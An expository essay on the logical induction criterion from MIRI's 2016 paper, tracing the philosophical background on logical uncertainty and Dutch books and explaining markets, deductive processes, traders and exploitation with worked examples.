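# The logical induction criterion as a cryptography-style definition from AI alignment research

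## Uncertainty about mathematical claims that are not yet proved

Logical induction is a mathematical theory of how a reasoner with limited time should assign probabilities to claims that logic or computation already settles but that the reasoner has not yet worked out. Five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the safety of advanced AI systems, published it in 2016. The theory is based on one condition, the logical induction criterion. Very roughly, the criterion treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices at which anyone may bet, and requires that no fast betting strategy can win without limit while risking only a limited sum. Cryptographers define security in a similar way, counting a cipher as secure when no fast program can break it.

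Mathematicians often form opinions about conjectures before anyone has proved or disproved them. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by two. In 2014 Yitang Zhang published a proof of a weaker result, that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) write that Zhang's result tempted them to raise their confidence in the conjecture itself. Because of its basic laws, ordinary probability theory can't be used to work out how much that confidence should rise.

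### Coin tosses and digits of pi

If a computer with one input wire and one output wire runs a program whose code you have read, you might still be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss you did not see. You might instead be unsure because the program works out whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even or odd, and you have not done the calculation.

The coin toss is a case of empirical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about how the world happens to be. You can learn how the coin fell only by looking, and Bayes' theorem then gives the rule for updating your probabilities on what you see. The digit of pi is a case of logical uncertainty. The definition of pi already fixes the answer, and you don't know it only because you haven't had time to work it out, so thinking alone can and should change your probabilities. Most practical questions involve both kinds. An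 engineer who doubts that a bridge will hold may not know what loads it will carry, and she may also not have solved the equations she has already written down.

Logicians make "already settled" precise by fixing a list of axioms. The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. A proof from PA is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a fixed rule. A program can therefore check any proof and, given unlimited time, print every provable sentence. A long enough search will settle any claim about a particular digit of pi, because the steps of the calculation can be written out as a proof or refutation in PA. Some sentences are independent of PA, meaning that PA neither proves nor refutes them, so searching longer for a proof in PA will never settle them. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to construct independent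 sentences, provided that PA proves only truths. One of them encodes "PA contains no contradiction".

### Why a coherent reasoner must know everything

Without a calculation, the sensible probability that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7 seems to be 1/10. Under the laws of probability, however, it must be 0 or 1, because a provable claim has probability 1, a disprovable claim has probability 0, and a calculation would prove or disprove this one.

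Suppose that the claim is true. Then it is true in every logically possible case, because the digits of pi are the same in all of them, and so 1+1=2 implies the claim. If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B), because B holds in every case where A does. Since 1+1=2 has probability 1, the claim about pi must also have probability 1. If the claim is false, the same argument applied to its negation shows that the claim must have probability 0. Either way 1/10 is wrong, and the reasoner can find out whether the right value is 0 or 1 only by computing the digit.

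Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. A reasoner who obeys the laws of probability is certain of every logical consequence of what she knows. *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (Eells, 1990) states it as two conditions. All logical truths have probability 1, and the probability that one or the other of two logically incompatible propositions holds is the sum of their probabilities. The second condition covers every incompatible pair, from obvious ones, such as the claims that a program outputs 0 and that it outputs 1 on the same input, to pairs whose conflict would take a thousand pages to prove.

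No program can be fully coherent about arithmetic, however long it runs before it answers. A coherent reasoner gives probability 1 to each sentence that PA proves and probability 0 to each sentence that PA refutes. A program that computed these probabilities could separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones by checking whether each probability is above or below one half. Logicians have shown that no program can make that separation correctly for all sentences.

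The difficulty has been on record since at least 1950. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, Good (1950) considered the claim that the millionth figure of pi is a 7. He wrote that it was natural to put the probability at about 1/10, "at any rate for betting purposes", but his theory forced him to reject that judgment, as most others would have. He traced the problem to an axiom that gives logically equivalent propositions equal probabilities, and suggested instead requiring equal probabilities if you *have seen* that the propositions are equivalent. A theorem then gets probability 1 when you prove it, and a set of beliefs that contains a contradiction becomes unreasonable only when the contradiction is found. Good thought the question also mattered in practice, since applied mathematicians commonly assume that a sequence has nearly reached its limit because its last three terms are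 close together, and chess players take similar short cuts.

Good's repair removes the contradiction between 1/10 and the axioms, but it does little to explain why 1/10 is a better probability than 9/10 for someone who has not done the calculation, since before the proof the choice rests on personal judgment. Garrabrant and colleagues make the same complaint about later proposals that relax the law until someone has proved the implication. They argue that the hard part is assigning probabilities before then, when relationships between claims are "suspected but unproven".

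### The Dutch book argument

Frank Ramsey (in 1931) and Bruno de Finetti (in 1937) gave an argument for obeying the laws of probability, including the ones that cause the trouble. Read a person's probability for a claim as the price at which she will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. Suppose she gives probability 0.6 to rain tomorrow and also 0.6 to no rain tomorrow. A bookie can sell her both tickets for a total of $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so she loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. If both probabilities were 0.3, the bookie could buy both tickets from her for a total of 60 cents and collect $1, so she would lose 40 cents.

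A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each acceptable at the person's own odds but together certain to lose her money. A person is open to a Dutch book if and only if her odds break the laws of probability, so these laws look like a minimum standard of good sense.

The tickets can also be on mathematical claims. A reasoner has read two programs, each of which prints either 0 or 1. She gives probability 0.5 to the claim that the first prints 1 and probability 0.7 to the claim that the second does. She has not noticed that the two programs compute the same thing. A bookie who has proved this without running either program buys a ticket on the first from her for 50 cents and sells her a ticket on the second for 70 cents. Either both tickets pay or neither does, so the bookie keeps 20 cents.

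The digit of pi is a more extreme case, because a single bet is enough for a Dutch book. Suppose a reasoner prices a ticket on "the 87,653rd digit is a 7" at 10 cents. If the claim is true, a bookie can buy the ticket from her and she loses 90 cents, and if it is false, a bookie can sell it to her and she loses 10 cents. The digit is the same in every logically possible case, so the loss is certain. Eells makes the general point that the bookie needs only logical and mathematical skill, not more knowledge of matters of fact than his victim. A reasoner is safe from every such bookie only if she has missed no logical fact.

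Defenders of the classical theory can answer that omniscience is an ideal, like the frictionless plane in physics, and that falling short of it is a fault even if nobody can avoid it. But this ideal is of little use to a reasoner who has to act before a calculation ends. In *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, first published in 1967, Hacking (2012) discusses a remark by the statistician Leonard Savage that a person who must bet on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The theory requires this wasteful calculation but does not specify which odds to accept without it.

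### A fairer bookie

Hacking kept the betting argument but required that the bookie know no more than the person betting, in mathematics as well as in matters of fact. He observed that a person can know p, know that p implies q, and know that the inference from them to q is valid, yet still not know q because she has never put them together. He therefore rewrote the laws of probability in terms of what is possible as far as the person knows, rather than what is logically possible. She must give probability 1 to a sentence she knows to be true, and she must add the probabilities of two sentences if she knows that they cannot both be true.

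Eells objected that this standard is too weak. If a reasoner has not noticed that her probabilities are incoherent, a bookie who knows only what she knows has not noticed either, and so cannot exploit the incoherence with a Dutch book. The standard then requires only that she not be knowingly incoherent, which someone who never checks her beliefs can easily satisfy.

Eells had come to the question from a puzzle about scientific evidence. Long before Einstein had his theory of gravitation, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit departed from Newtonian predictions, yet the orbit seemed to count strongly in the theory's favour. On the standard account, evidence you already know cannot support a theory, because once you are certain of a piece of evidence E, the probability of the theory given E equals the probability it already had. The philosopher Daniel Garber suggested in 1983 that confidence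 rose because of the discovery that the theory implies the orbit. That implication is a logical fact, so a logically omniscient reasoner would already have known it.

So Garber also needed a reasoner who could miss logical facts, and he let the type of logic determine which ones. In his main example, the reasoner must be certain of every tautology, meaning a sentence that is true solely because of the meanings of words such as "and", "or" and "not". She need not be certain of truths that depend on other logical structure, such as the word "all". Eells thought this was the wrong place to draw the line, because the reasoner must be certain of tautologies too long for anybody to check but need not be certain that "for all x, if x is F then x is F".

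He concluded that the line should follow complexity, so a rational person has to see the simple logical facts but may miss sufficiently complicated ones. He added that rationality perhaps comes in degrees, according to where a person's line falls, and left the construction of such a measure to others. This seems to be the part of the philosophical debate most useful to later work, because it turns a vague complaint about unrealistic standards into a request for a definition.

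Computer science offers polynomial time as a way to draw the line between what a reasoner with limited computing power should and should not be expected to work out. A program runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is at most some fixed power of the size of its input, such as n² or n³ for an input of size n. Computer scientists commonly treat such programs as the efficient ones. At n = 100, a program that needs n² steps takes 10,000 of them, and a program that needs 2ⁿ steps takes more than 10³⁰. The notion applies only to an endless family of questions, because a program could store the answer to any single question in advance. It can therefore help us judge how a reasoner handles the whole sequence "the nth digit of pi is a 7" as n grows, but not whether she ought to know the 87,653rd digit. Garrabrant and colleagues accept that limitation, and their criterion protects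 the reasoner only against betting strategies that a polynomial-time program can generate.

### Beliefs about programs that have not run

Uncertainty about unproved mathematical claims had mostly occupied philosophers and statisticians, but alignment researchers had their own reason to care about it. An AI system that reasons about programs holds beliefs about computations it has not carried out. Before it installs a piece of code or builds a successor, it has to judge what that program would do, and the program may take too long to run, or may never finish. Some of these programs are its own, so it may need to predict what it will conclude tomorrow after more thought, and decide whether to trust that conclusion over today's. Garrabrant and colleagues also point to decision procedures that compare what would happen if their own fixed algorithm gave one output or another, though only one output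 is logically possible. An omniscient reasoner would already be certain which output that was, so a theory that assumes omniscience does not help describe the beliefs of a machine that is still working it out. MIRI's agent-foundations programme, which studied the mathematics of idealised agents, needed an account of those beliefs, and in 2016 there was no agreed test of whether a proposed account was any good.

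## How MIRI got from a list of requirements to one condition

MIRI put the problem on its research agenda two years before it published the criterion. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that tests alone cannot justify trust in a system smarter than its designers, because such a system may find strategies that no test covered. The designers would also need a precise statement of the problem the system is supposed to solve and an explanation of why this system should solve it. The explanation has to wait until such systems exist, but they thought work on the statement could begin at once.

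Soares and Fallenstein compared the situation with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible moves. No computer can finish that search, but without the idea of the tree it would be hard to explain why any practical shortcut works. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an ideal of this sort for general reasoning. Logical uncertainty was one of four topics in which they thought it was missing, along with decision theory, models of a world that contains the reasoner, and reasoning about agents smarter than oneself.

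MIRI's researchers split the problem into two questions. One was what counts as a possibility for a reasoner who has not yet run a program, since only one output is logically possible. The standard answer, which goes back to the logician Haim Gaifman in 1964, is that a possibility is a complete theory, which gives a verdict of true or false on every sentence without contradicting itself. PA leaves some sentences open, so many complete theories agree with it, and a coherent reasoner spreads her probability over them. A reasoner with limited time can approximate this by keeping each set of verdicts until she finds a contradiction in it.

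The remaining question was how much probability each theory should get before any reasoning is done. Soares and Fallenstein thought no existing proposal for this "logical prior" was satisfactory. They added that part of the difficulty was not knowing which properties it should have, or which were possible.

### Seventeen requirements

In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues also wrote that nobody could say what would count as a solution, so a common tactic was to list the properties that a good reasoner should intuitively have and look for connections and conflicts among them. They collected 17 such requirements from the literature, some of them decades old.

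The most basic requirement is that a program must be able to produce the probabilities and refine them over time. Even this rules out an otherwise attractive prior that Marcus Hutter and colleagues proposed in 2013. Another requirement is coherence in the limit, meaning that the probabilities the reasoner would reach with unlimited time must obey the laws of probability.

A reasoner can be coherent in the limit and still reason very badly in the meantime. For example, she could give probability 1 both to the claim that a certain program outputs 0 on input 7 and to the claim that it outputs 1, and correct herself only after running the program. Approximate coherence is therefore a separate requirement. Once she sees that the two claims exclude each other, her probabilities for them should add up to at most 1, even if she can't yet prove either.

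A reasoner should also learn statistical patterns, so that she gives a digit of pi she hasn't calculated a 10% chance of being a 7. She should not be dogmatic, which means not settling on probability 0 for a sentence without a refutation, or 1 without a proof. She should expect her later beliefs about a hard problem to be more accurate than her present ones. Gödel and others showed in the 1930s that a formal proof system cannot have strong forms of this self-trust, yet human mathematicians manage it fairly well. And nobody should be able in practice to run a Dutch book against her, the weakened betting standard that Hacking and Eells had called for.

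The logical induction algorithm meets all of these requirements and five more. Its probabilities are calibrated, so claims it gives a 30% probability turn out to be true about 30% of the time. It gives positive probability to any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, even if there are infinitely many. With enough time, it predicts at least as well as Ray Solomonoff's universal semimeasure, an idealised predictor that no program can compute. Its conditional probabilities approximately follow Bayes' theorem, and it has accurate beliefs about its own beliefs.

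The algorithm fails three requirements. It fails efficiency because it is far too slow to use. It also fails decision rationality, which means concentrating on the claims that matter for a decision and spending only as much computation as the decision needs. The third is Gaifman inductivity, which concerns general claims and conflicts with requirements that the algorithm does meet.

Garrabrant and colleagues call the two remaining cases interesting but unclear. One is the use of old evidence, the puzzle about Mercury's orbit that had led Eells to the subject. The other is questions with impossible premises. For example, a mathematician asked what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false may answer that there would be elliptic curves of a kind now known not to exist. In standard logic this answer is no better than any other, because everything follows from a contradiction.

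### Why no reasoner can meet the whole list

Gaifman's requirement applies to claims that begin "for every x". As a reasoner sees more and more instances of such a claim, all of them true, its confidence in the claim should approach certainty. No reasoner can meet this requirement while also being computable and coherent in the limit, even though the requirement seems like an ordinary part of learning from examples.

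The conflict arises if every general claim must have probability 1 in the limit whenever all its instances do. PA proves every true statement that a finite calculation can check and refutes every false one, so a coherent reasoner gets them all right in the limit. The same then holds for any claim that every number has some checkable property. If the claim is true, all its instances have probability 1, so the claim does too. If it is false, some counterexample has probability 1, so the claim has probability 0.

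She is therefore also right about the negations of these claims, which have the form "there is a y such that". Claims of the form "for every x there is a y such that" have only instances of that form, so she is right about them too. By the same step, she is right about claims with longer strings of "for every" and "there is", and so about every sentence of arithmetic.

In the 1930s Alfred Tarski showed that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. If a program's probabilities converged to 1 on every true sentence and 0 on every false one, the true sentences would be exactly those whose probability stays above one half after some day. A formula of arithmetic can express that condition, so no program's probabilities can converge to these limits.

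In 2013 Sawin and Demski proved a related result that assumes much less coherence. As Garrabrant and colleagues report it, no belief state that is Gaifman inductive, non-dogmatic and coherent even in a very weak sense can be computably approximated. At least one requirement has to be dropped, and it can hardly be computability in a theory meant to describe what machines can do. Garrabrant and colleagues dropped Gaifman inductivity.

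The sentence "PA contains no contradiction" shows how Gaifman's requirement conflicts with non-dogmatism. The sentence is equivalent to the claim that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction from PA, and a program can check the numbers one by one. If PA is consistent, every check succeeds, and Gaifman's requirement would bring the reasoner to certainty. But PA does not prove the sentence, so a non-dogmatic reasoner who relies on PA stays short of certainty no matter how many checks succeed. I think this caution is defensible, since no finite number of checks can prove the sentence.

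### Partial answers, 2014 to 2016

As these conflicts emerged, MIRI researchers worked on parts of the list. Paul Christiano's 2014 technical report, *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics*, is one of the proposals that relax a law of probability until a proof is found, leaving open what to believe before then. Christiano also proposed a logical prior, as Abram Demski had in 2012, but Soares and Fallenstein found neither fully satisfactory.

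Demski's prior came with a program that approximates it increasingly well but guarantees coherence only in the limit. The next papers were therefore about getting good probabilities before the limit. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, proposed a test based on a sequence of enormous powers of 3. The first is 3³ = 27, the second is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, and the third is a tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below, whose first digit nobody is ever likely to know.

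Under Benford's law, the first digit is a 1 about 30.1% of the time in many collections of numbers, and mathematicians have proved that the powers of 3 follow it. A program passes the Benford test if it answers within a fixed time limit and the probability it assigns to "the first digit of the nth number is a 1" approaches 0.301 as n grows.

A programmer could pass by writing 0.301 into the code, so the paper extends the test to every sequence of sentences that looks like the tosses of a biased coin. If a short program picks out some of the sentences, the share of true ones among the first m it picks must stay within c·k·√(log log m)/√m of the coin's bias p, where k is the length of the program in bits and c is a constant. Real coin tosses would almost surely stay within such a bound. The reasoner's probabilities must approach p on every such sequence.

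The paper gives an algorithm that passes the test. For each candidate probability for a sentence, the algorithm uses short programs to pick out classes of sentences that include that sentence, and counts how often the members already proved or disproved were true. It then outputs the candidate that the counts contradict least. But the test covers only frequencies. The paper leaves open whether the algorithm's probability for an independent sentence converges, and whether any program could pass the test and also be coherent in the limit.

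*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) started from logical relations instead. Here Mₙ(A) is the probability that the reasoner gives to sentence A on day n. The main condition covers any three sequences of sentences, Aₙ, Bₙ and Cₙ, that a program can write down in polynomial time. If the axioms prove for every n that exactly one of the three sentences is true, then Mₙ(Aₙ) + Mₙ(Bₙ) + Mₙ(Cₙ) must approach 1 as n grows. The definition also requires that the probability given to a contradiction approach 0, and that Mₙ(Aₙ) converge whenever each Aₙ provably implies the next.

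This has consequences well before the limit. Let every Aₙ be a theorem, and let Bₙ and Cₙ both be the same contradiction. Exactly one of the three is true, so the sum of their probabilities approaches 1. The contradiction's probability approaches 0, so Mₙ(Aₙ) approaches 1. The reasoner thus comes to assign the theorems probabilities near 1 about as fast as the program can write them down, even if their shortest proofs grow faster than exponentially. A modified version of Demski's algorithm meets the definition. The algorithm runs random programs, treats their output as claims, and keeps the claims that it has not found to contradict those it has already accepted.

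An inductively coherent reasoner need not assign 10% probability to the claim that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is a 7. *Inductive Coherence* states this limitation and leaves open how to reconcile its definition with the work on the Benford test.

Also in April 2016, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, treated the problem as one of learning which experts to trust. A program watches the results of small computations and predicts the results of large ones by consulting a collection of experts. The results arrive later and later, so an expert can make many predictions before anyone can check the first.

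Their example is a series of fair coins. The forecasters must predict the first coin once, the second 10 times, the third 100 times and so on, and they see how a coin fell only after making all their predictions about it. An honest forecaster always says 50%, and a gambler always says heads. Under squared error, the honest forecaster loses 1/4 on each prediction, while the gambler loses either 0 or 1. The latest coin accounts for about nine-tenths of all the predictions so far. Whenever it lands heads, the gambler's total loss is at most about a tenth of the number of predictions, against a quarter for the honest forecaster, so the gambler leads. The honest forecaster regains the lead whenever a coin lands tails, so total scores never identify the better forecaster.

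Their algorithm, EvOp, gets around this by comparing forecasters only on sparse sets of predictions, chosen so that each outcome is known before the next prediction in the set. If some forecaster in the collection is optimal on a subsequence, EvOp's predictions converge to that forecaster's. If no forecaster is optimal, EvOp guarantees nothing, even if some are good. They say that even "weak" is too kind a word for their bounds on how long convergence takes, and they had no reason to expect EvOp to be coherent. To apply the result to digits of pi, they would also have needed a definition of "random as far as any polynomial-time forecaster can tell", and they had not found one that satisfied them.

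### Two requirements at once

By the spring of 2016, MIRI had one family of methods that learned frequencies and another that learned logical relations. *New paper: "Logical induction"*, MIRI's September 2016 announcement of the result, traces the discovery to this split. About six months before the announcement, MIRI had posed the problem of recognising both statistical patterns and patterns in what is provable. Recognising either kind alone was not very hard, but the simple algorithms for one seemed "quite incompatible" with those for the other. Scott Garrabrant found logical induction while trying to do both.

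His solution was the criterion that no efficiently computable trader can exploit the market. Betting brings the two kinds of pattern together because a reasoner who misses either a logical relation or a frequency can lose money. If her prices for two mutually exclusive claims add up to more than $1, a trader can sell her both for a sure gain, as the bookie did with the tickets on rain. If she pays 50 cents for each ticket that a late digit of pi is a 7, a trader can keep selling her tickets and win about nine times in ten.

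The criterion also handles the gambler with the coins, because it considers every way a trader's unsettled bets could turn out. A trader whose possible losses grow without limit does not count as exploiting the market, even if the latest coin landed in his favor.

Most of the ideas behind the criterion already existed. The weakened Dutch book came from Hacking and Eells. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in 2013 that any answer to logical uncertainty would have to involve computational complexity. Polynomial-time programs already appear in both of the April papers. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock used prediction markets to build a learning algorithm in 2012. Garrabrant and colleagues credit all of this earlier work.

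MIRI's researchers designed their algorithm to meet only two of the 17 requirements, computability and approximate inexploitability, and proved that the other ten it meets follow from these two. They take this as evidence that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning is, much as the many good properties that follow from avoiding Dutch books support ordinary probability theory. They concede that there is "ample room to disagree" about how well the algorithm meets some requirements, because certain properties hold only in the limit or with errors that shrink slowly.

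### Deconfusion, a word from 2018

Two years after the paper, MIRI began calling this kind of progress "deconfusion". Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, defined it as, roughly, making it possible to think about a topic without "continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gives the example of infinity. At the age of ten he was puzzled that 8 plus infinity is still infinity, and wondered what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. He writes that the best mathematicians of 1700 were no better off, but that by the age of 20 he could think clearly about infinity because later mathematicians had worked out coherent concepts that he could learn.

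Soares gives logical induction as an example of deconfusion and lists it among MIRI's past successes. He writes that a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to assign "sane-seeming" probabilities to mathematical facts, and now somebody could. This change excited him more than any particular theorem or algorithm in the paper, and he calls the paper "an artifact witnessing that deconfusion". He also says that logical inductors are an interesting hint about how probabilistic reasoning about mathematics works, but not a full answer.

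Soares was one of the paper's five authors, and he was writing partly to explain to sceptics and possible recruits why MIRI's work mattered, but the earlier documents largely support his account. The 2014 agenda, with its story about Poe and Shannon, already contains the idea but not the word, and in it the researchers admit that they don't know which properties to ask for. The clearest evidence is in the paper on unbounded delays, published five months before the solution. It asks what the "correct" probabilities are for a fact that a reasoner could compute but lacks the resources to. It then explicitly sidesteps the question by replacing the digits of pi with random coins, for which correct probabilities exist. That is quite close to what Soares means by confusion, since the researchers had no answer and could not say what would make one right.

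The fit is looser in other places. Some of the field's concepts, such as Gaifman's account of coherence, had been precise for decades, and proving the 2013 impossibility theorem took clear thinking. Soares's claim that nobody could write down any "sane-seeming" theory depends heavily on that qualifier, since Demski had written down a theory in 2012, though it was poor at guessing before a proof arrived. According to MIRI, Garrabrant reached the criterion by trying to make two algorithms work together, which is ordinary mathematical problem-solving.

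The list of 17 requirements also should not be treated as a test set in advance, because it appears in the same paper as the criterion, which offers it "for historical context". *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), the shorter version, also presents the requirements before the criterion. A score of 12 out of 17 would be more impressive if the list had been published first. But many of the requirements come from Good, Gaifman, Savage and others who wrote half a century earlier, so MIRI had limited room to choose ones that suited its result.

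The remaining confusion concerns a problem that mattered to MIRI. One reason Soares and Fallenstein gave for studying logical uncertainty was that a theory of decisions needs it. To work out what would follow from an output it will not give, a program must reason from an impossible premise. Reasoning from such premises falls under one of the two requirements that Garrabrant and colleagues could not clearly say they had met.

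## The criterion, term by term

A market satisfies Garrabrant's logical induction criterion relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market relative to that process. Such a market is called a logical inductor, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable one exists for every deductive process. Whether a trader exploits the market depends on whether a certain set of dollar amounts has a lower limit and an upper limit.

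### Prices and proofs

A market is a computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, P₃, …, one for each day. Each list gives every sentence of a formal language a price between 0 and 1. Prices are rational numbers so that a program can write them out exactly. If Pₙ(A) = 0.75, the reasoner's probability for A on day n is 75%, and anyone may buy or sell a share in A for 75 cents. A share pays $1 if A is true and nothing otherwise, like the tickets in the Dutch book argument.

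This definition doesn't require the prices to behave like probabilities. A valid price list can put a sentence and its negation at 90 cents each. A reasoner who keeps publishing that list has a market, but the market is not a logical inductor.

The reasoner has to write her prices down because it is otherwise hard to say what she believes. Most people know that "1+1 is even" and "1+1+1+1 is even" are true. Given a long sum of 1s, they have to stop and count, and it is unclear whether they knew the answer beforehand. The definition avoids this question by treating only what is on the reasoner's list for day n as her beliefs on that day. Garrabrant and colleagues picture a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day, which she fills in one column a day. Once she notices the rule about even numbers of 1s, she can program her computer to fill in those rows.

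Proved sentences come from a deductive process, a computable procedure that has released a finite set of sentences, Dₙ, by day n and never withdraws any. One can think of Dₙ as the contents, on day n, of a database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters.

The definition sets no minimum speed for listing sentences. In the standard example, a theorem whose shortest proof has a billion characters is listed on day one billion. The sentences don't have to be about mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues note that they could describe the bits of a webcam image, and the reasoner would then learn to predict the video.

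### Worlds not yet ruled out

On most days, most shares have no settled value because nobody has proved or refuted the sentences they depend on. The definition therefore values a trader's shares separately in each world that the deductive process has not yet ruled out.

A world assigns true or false to every sentence. A world counts on day n if it makes every sentence in Dₙ true and respects the usual meanings of "and", "or", "not" and "if". If such a world makes A true, it must make "not A" false and "A or B" true. Once the process releases "A or B", worlds in which A and B are both false no longer count.

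These tests cover very little of logic. The sentence "1+1=2" contains none of the four words, so it is false in some worlds until the deductive process releases it or other sentences that imply it. "Every number is even or odd" does contain "or", but "every" governs the whole sentence, so the tests treat it as a single unit. Even the logical laws for "every" have to come from the deductive process, as theorems.

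This is roughly Garber's distinction between tautologies and other logical truths. Eells's objection to it has less force here because the definition uses the distinction to value shares, while the reasoner may still misprice a long tautology for years.

The criterion requires plausible worlds to be propositionally consistent only with Dₙ so that a program can calculate what a trader's holdings might be worth. The holdings on any day involve finitely many sentences, so a program can list every combination of truth values for them and check each against Dₙ. No program can decide in general whether a world is consistent with all of PA. As the deductive process releases more theorems, it rules out more worlds. If it eventually releases every theorem of PA, the worlds that are never ruled out are exactly the complete consistent theories that extend PA.

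### Orders written as formulas

A trading strategy for day n is a set of orders to buy or sell shares in finitely many sentences. The size of each order is a formula that can use any price from day n or earlier. A trader can build the formula from prices and rational numbers by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two quantities, and dividing by a quantity that is at least 1.

For example, a trader might order max(0, P₆(A) − P₇(B)) shares of some sentence on day 7. If A cost 50 cents on day 6 and B costs 20 cents on day 7, the trader orders 0.3 shares. If A cost less than B, the trader orders none.

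A negative size means a sale. A trader can sell shares it does not own, but it then owes $1 for each one if the sentence is true. The reasoner is the other party to every trade and must accept any quantity at her listed price.

The strategy also records the cash. Suppose a trader buys 3 shares of A at 40 cents and sells 2 shares of B at 30 cents. It pays $1.20 and receives 60 cents, so the trade is −0.6 + 3A − 2B. Every trade is worth zero at that day's prices, because the trader pays what the shares cost. The trader gains or loses only in a world where the shares' value differs from the reasoner's prices.

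A trader is a sequence of these strategies, T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, one for each day. It is efficiently computable if a single program, given n, outputs Tₙ in time polynomial in n.

A trader's time limit applies only to writing its formulas. The formulas represent prices as symbols, and the day's price list supplies their values, so a trader can react to prices it would never have had time to compute. The market and the deductive process must be computable, but neither has a time limit.

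The criterion covers every such program, whether or not anybody has a reason to run it. If a trader exploits the reasoner only because of a number that happens to be in its code, the reasoner still fails the criterion.

### What counts as exploiting

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate a single day's trade with a trader who knows some arithmetic and doubts one of the reasoner's confident conjectures. "1+1=2" costs 90 cents, "1+1≠2" costs 5 cents, and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, costs 98 cents. The trader buys 4 shares of the first, sells 3 of the second and sells 1 of the third. It pays $3.60 and receives $1.13, so it is $2.47 out of pocket. Its net worth then depends on the world:

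| World | Value of the shares | Net worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1+1=2 is true, Goldbach is true | $4 − $1 = $3 | +$0.53 |
| 1+1=2 is true, Goldbach is false | $4 | +$1.53 |
| 1+1=2 is false, Goldbach is true | −$3 − $1 = −$4 | −$6.47 |
| 1+1=2 is false, Goldbach is false | −$3 | −$5.47 |

When the deductive process releases "1+1=2", the last two rows disappear, and the trader is ahead whatever becomes of Goldbach's conjecture.

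In general, let sᵢ(A) be the number of shares of A that the trader bought on day i, with sales counted as negative. Let W(A) be 1 if A is true in world W and 0 if it is false. The trader's net worth on day n in world W is the sum, over all days i up to n and all sentences A, of

sᵢ(A) × (W(A) − Pᵢ(A)).

Garrabrant and colleagues write this sum as W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ), the value that W gives to all the trades so far. Writing PC(Dₙ) for the worlds not yet ruled out on day n, they collect all the possible net worths into one set:

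{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, … and W in PC(Dₙ) }

A trader exploits the market, relative to the deductive process, if the set of plausible assessments of the trader's net worth is bounded below and not bounded above. "Logical Induction" uses this term for the values of the trader's holdings on each day, in every world propositionally consistent with what the deductive process has output by that day.

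"Bounded below" means that the trader's losses never exceed some fixed amount, on any day, in any world not ruled out by that day. "Not bounded above" means that for any amount, there is some day, and some world not ruled out by that day, in which the trader's gains exceed it.

### Three trades

In the simplest example, the reasoner prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Suppose the deductive process releases the sentence on day 100. By day 99 the trader has spent $49.50, so its net worth is −$49.50 in the worlds where the sentence is false and its shares are worthless. Its net worth never falls lower, because from day 100 the only worlds left are those where the sentence is true. In those worlds its net worth on day n is n/2 dollars. The trader's possible net worths have a lower limit but no upper limit, so it exploits the market.

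If the reasoner had instead raised the price to $1 on day 100 and kept it there, the trader's gains would have stopped at $49.50. A finite loss is not exploitation, so a market can make this mistake, or any finite number of similar ones, and still satisfy the criterion.

In the next example, PA proves "A or B" but never settles A or B individually. The trader buys 10 shares of A at 20 cents and 10 shares of B at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Until "A or B" is proved, there are worlds in which both sentences are false and the trader has lost the $5. If exactly one is true, it is $5 ahead, and if both are true, it is $15 ahead.

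Once the process releases "A or B", it rules out the worlds in which both are false. The shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining world, so the trader is at least $5 ahead. If it can place the same order every day, its gains grow without limit, while its possible losses stop growing on the day of the proof. It exploits the market even though PA proves neither A nor B and no share ever pays out.

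In an early draft of the paper, dated August 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues gave the example of a sentence and its negation, both priced at 40 cents forever. A trader can buy one share of each every day, as the bookie did with the underpriced tickets on rain. Exactly one of the two is true in every world that counts under the final definition, so the trader gains 20 cents a day from the start, without waiting for a proof.

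In the third trade, the size of the order depends on the prices. "Not not A" means the same as A, but a reasoner may price them differently. If A is cheaper by d dollars, the trader buys d shares of A and sells d shares of "not not A". If A is more expensive, it does the reverse.

Suppose A costs 40 cents and "not not A" costs 60 cents. The trader buys 0.2 shares of A for 8 cents and sells 0.2 shares of "not not A" for 12 cents. The two holdings cancel in every plausible world, so the trader gains 4 cents at no risk. The trader doesn't need to know what A says or whether it is true.

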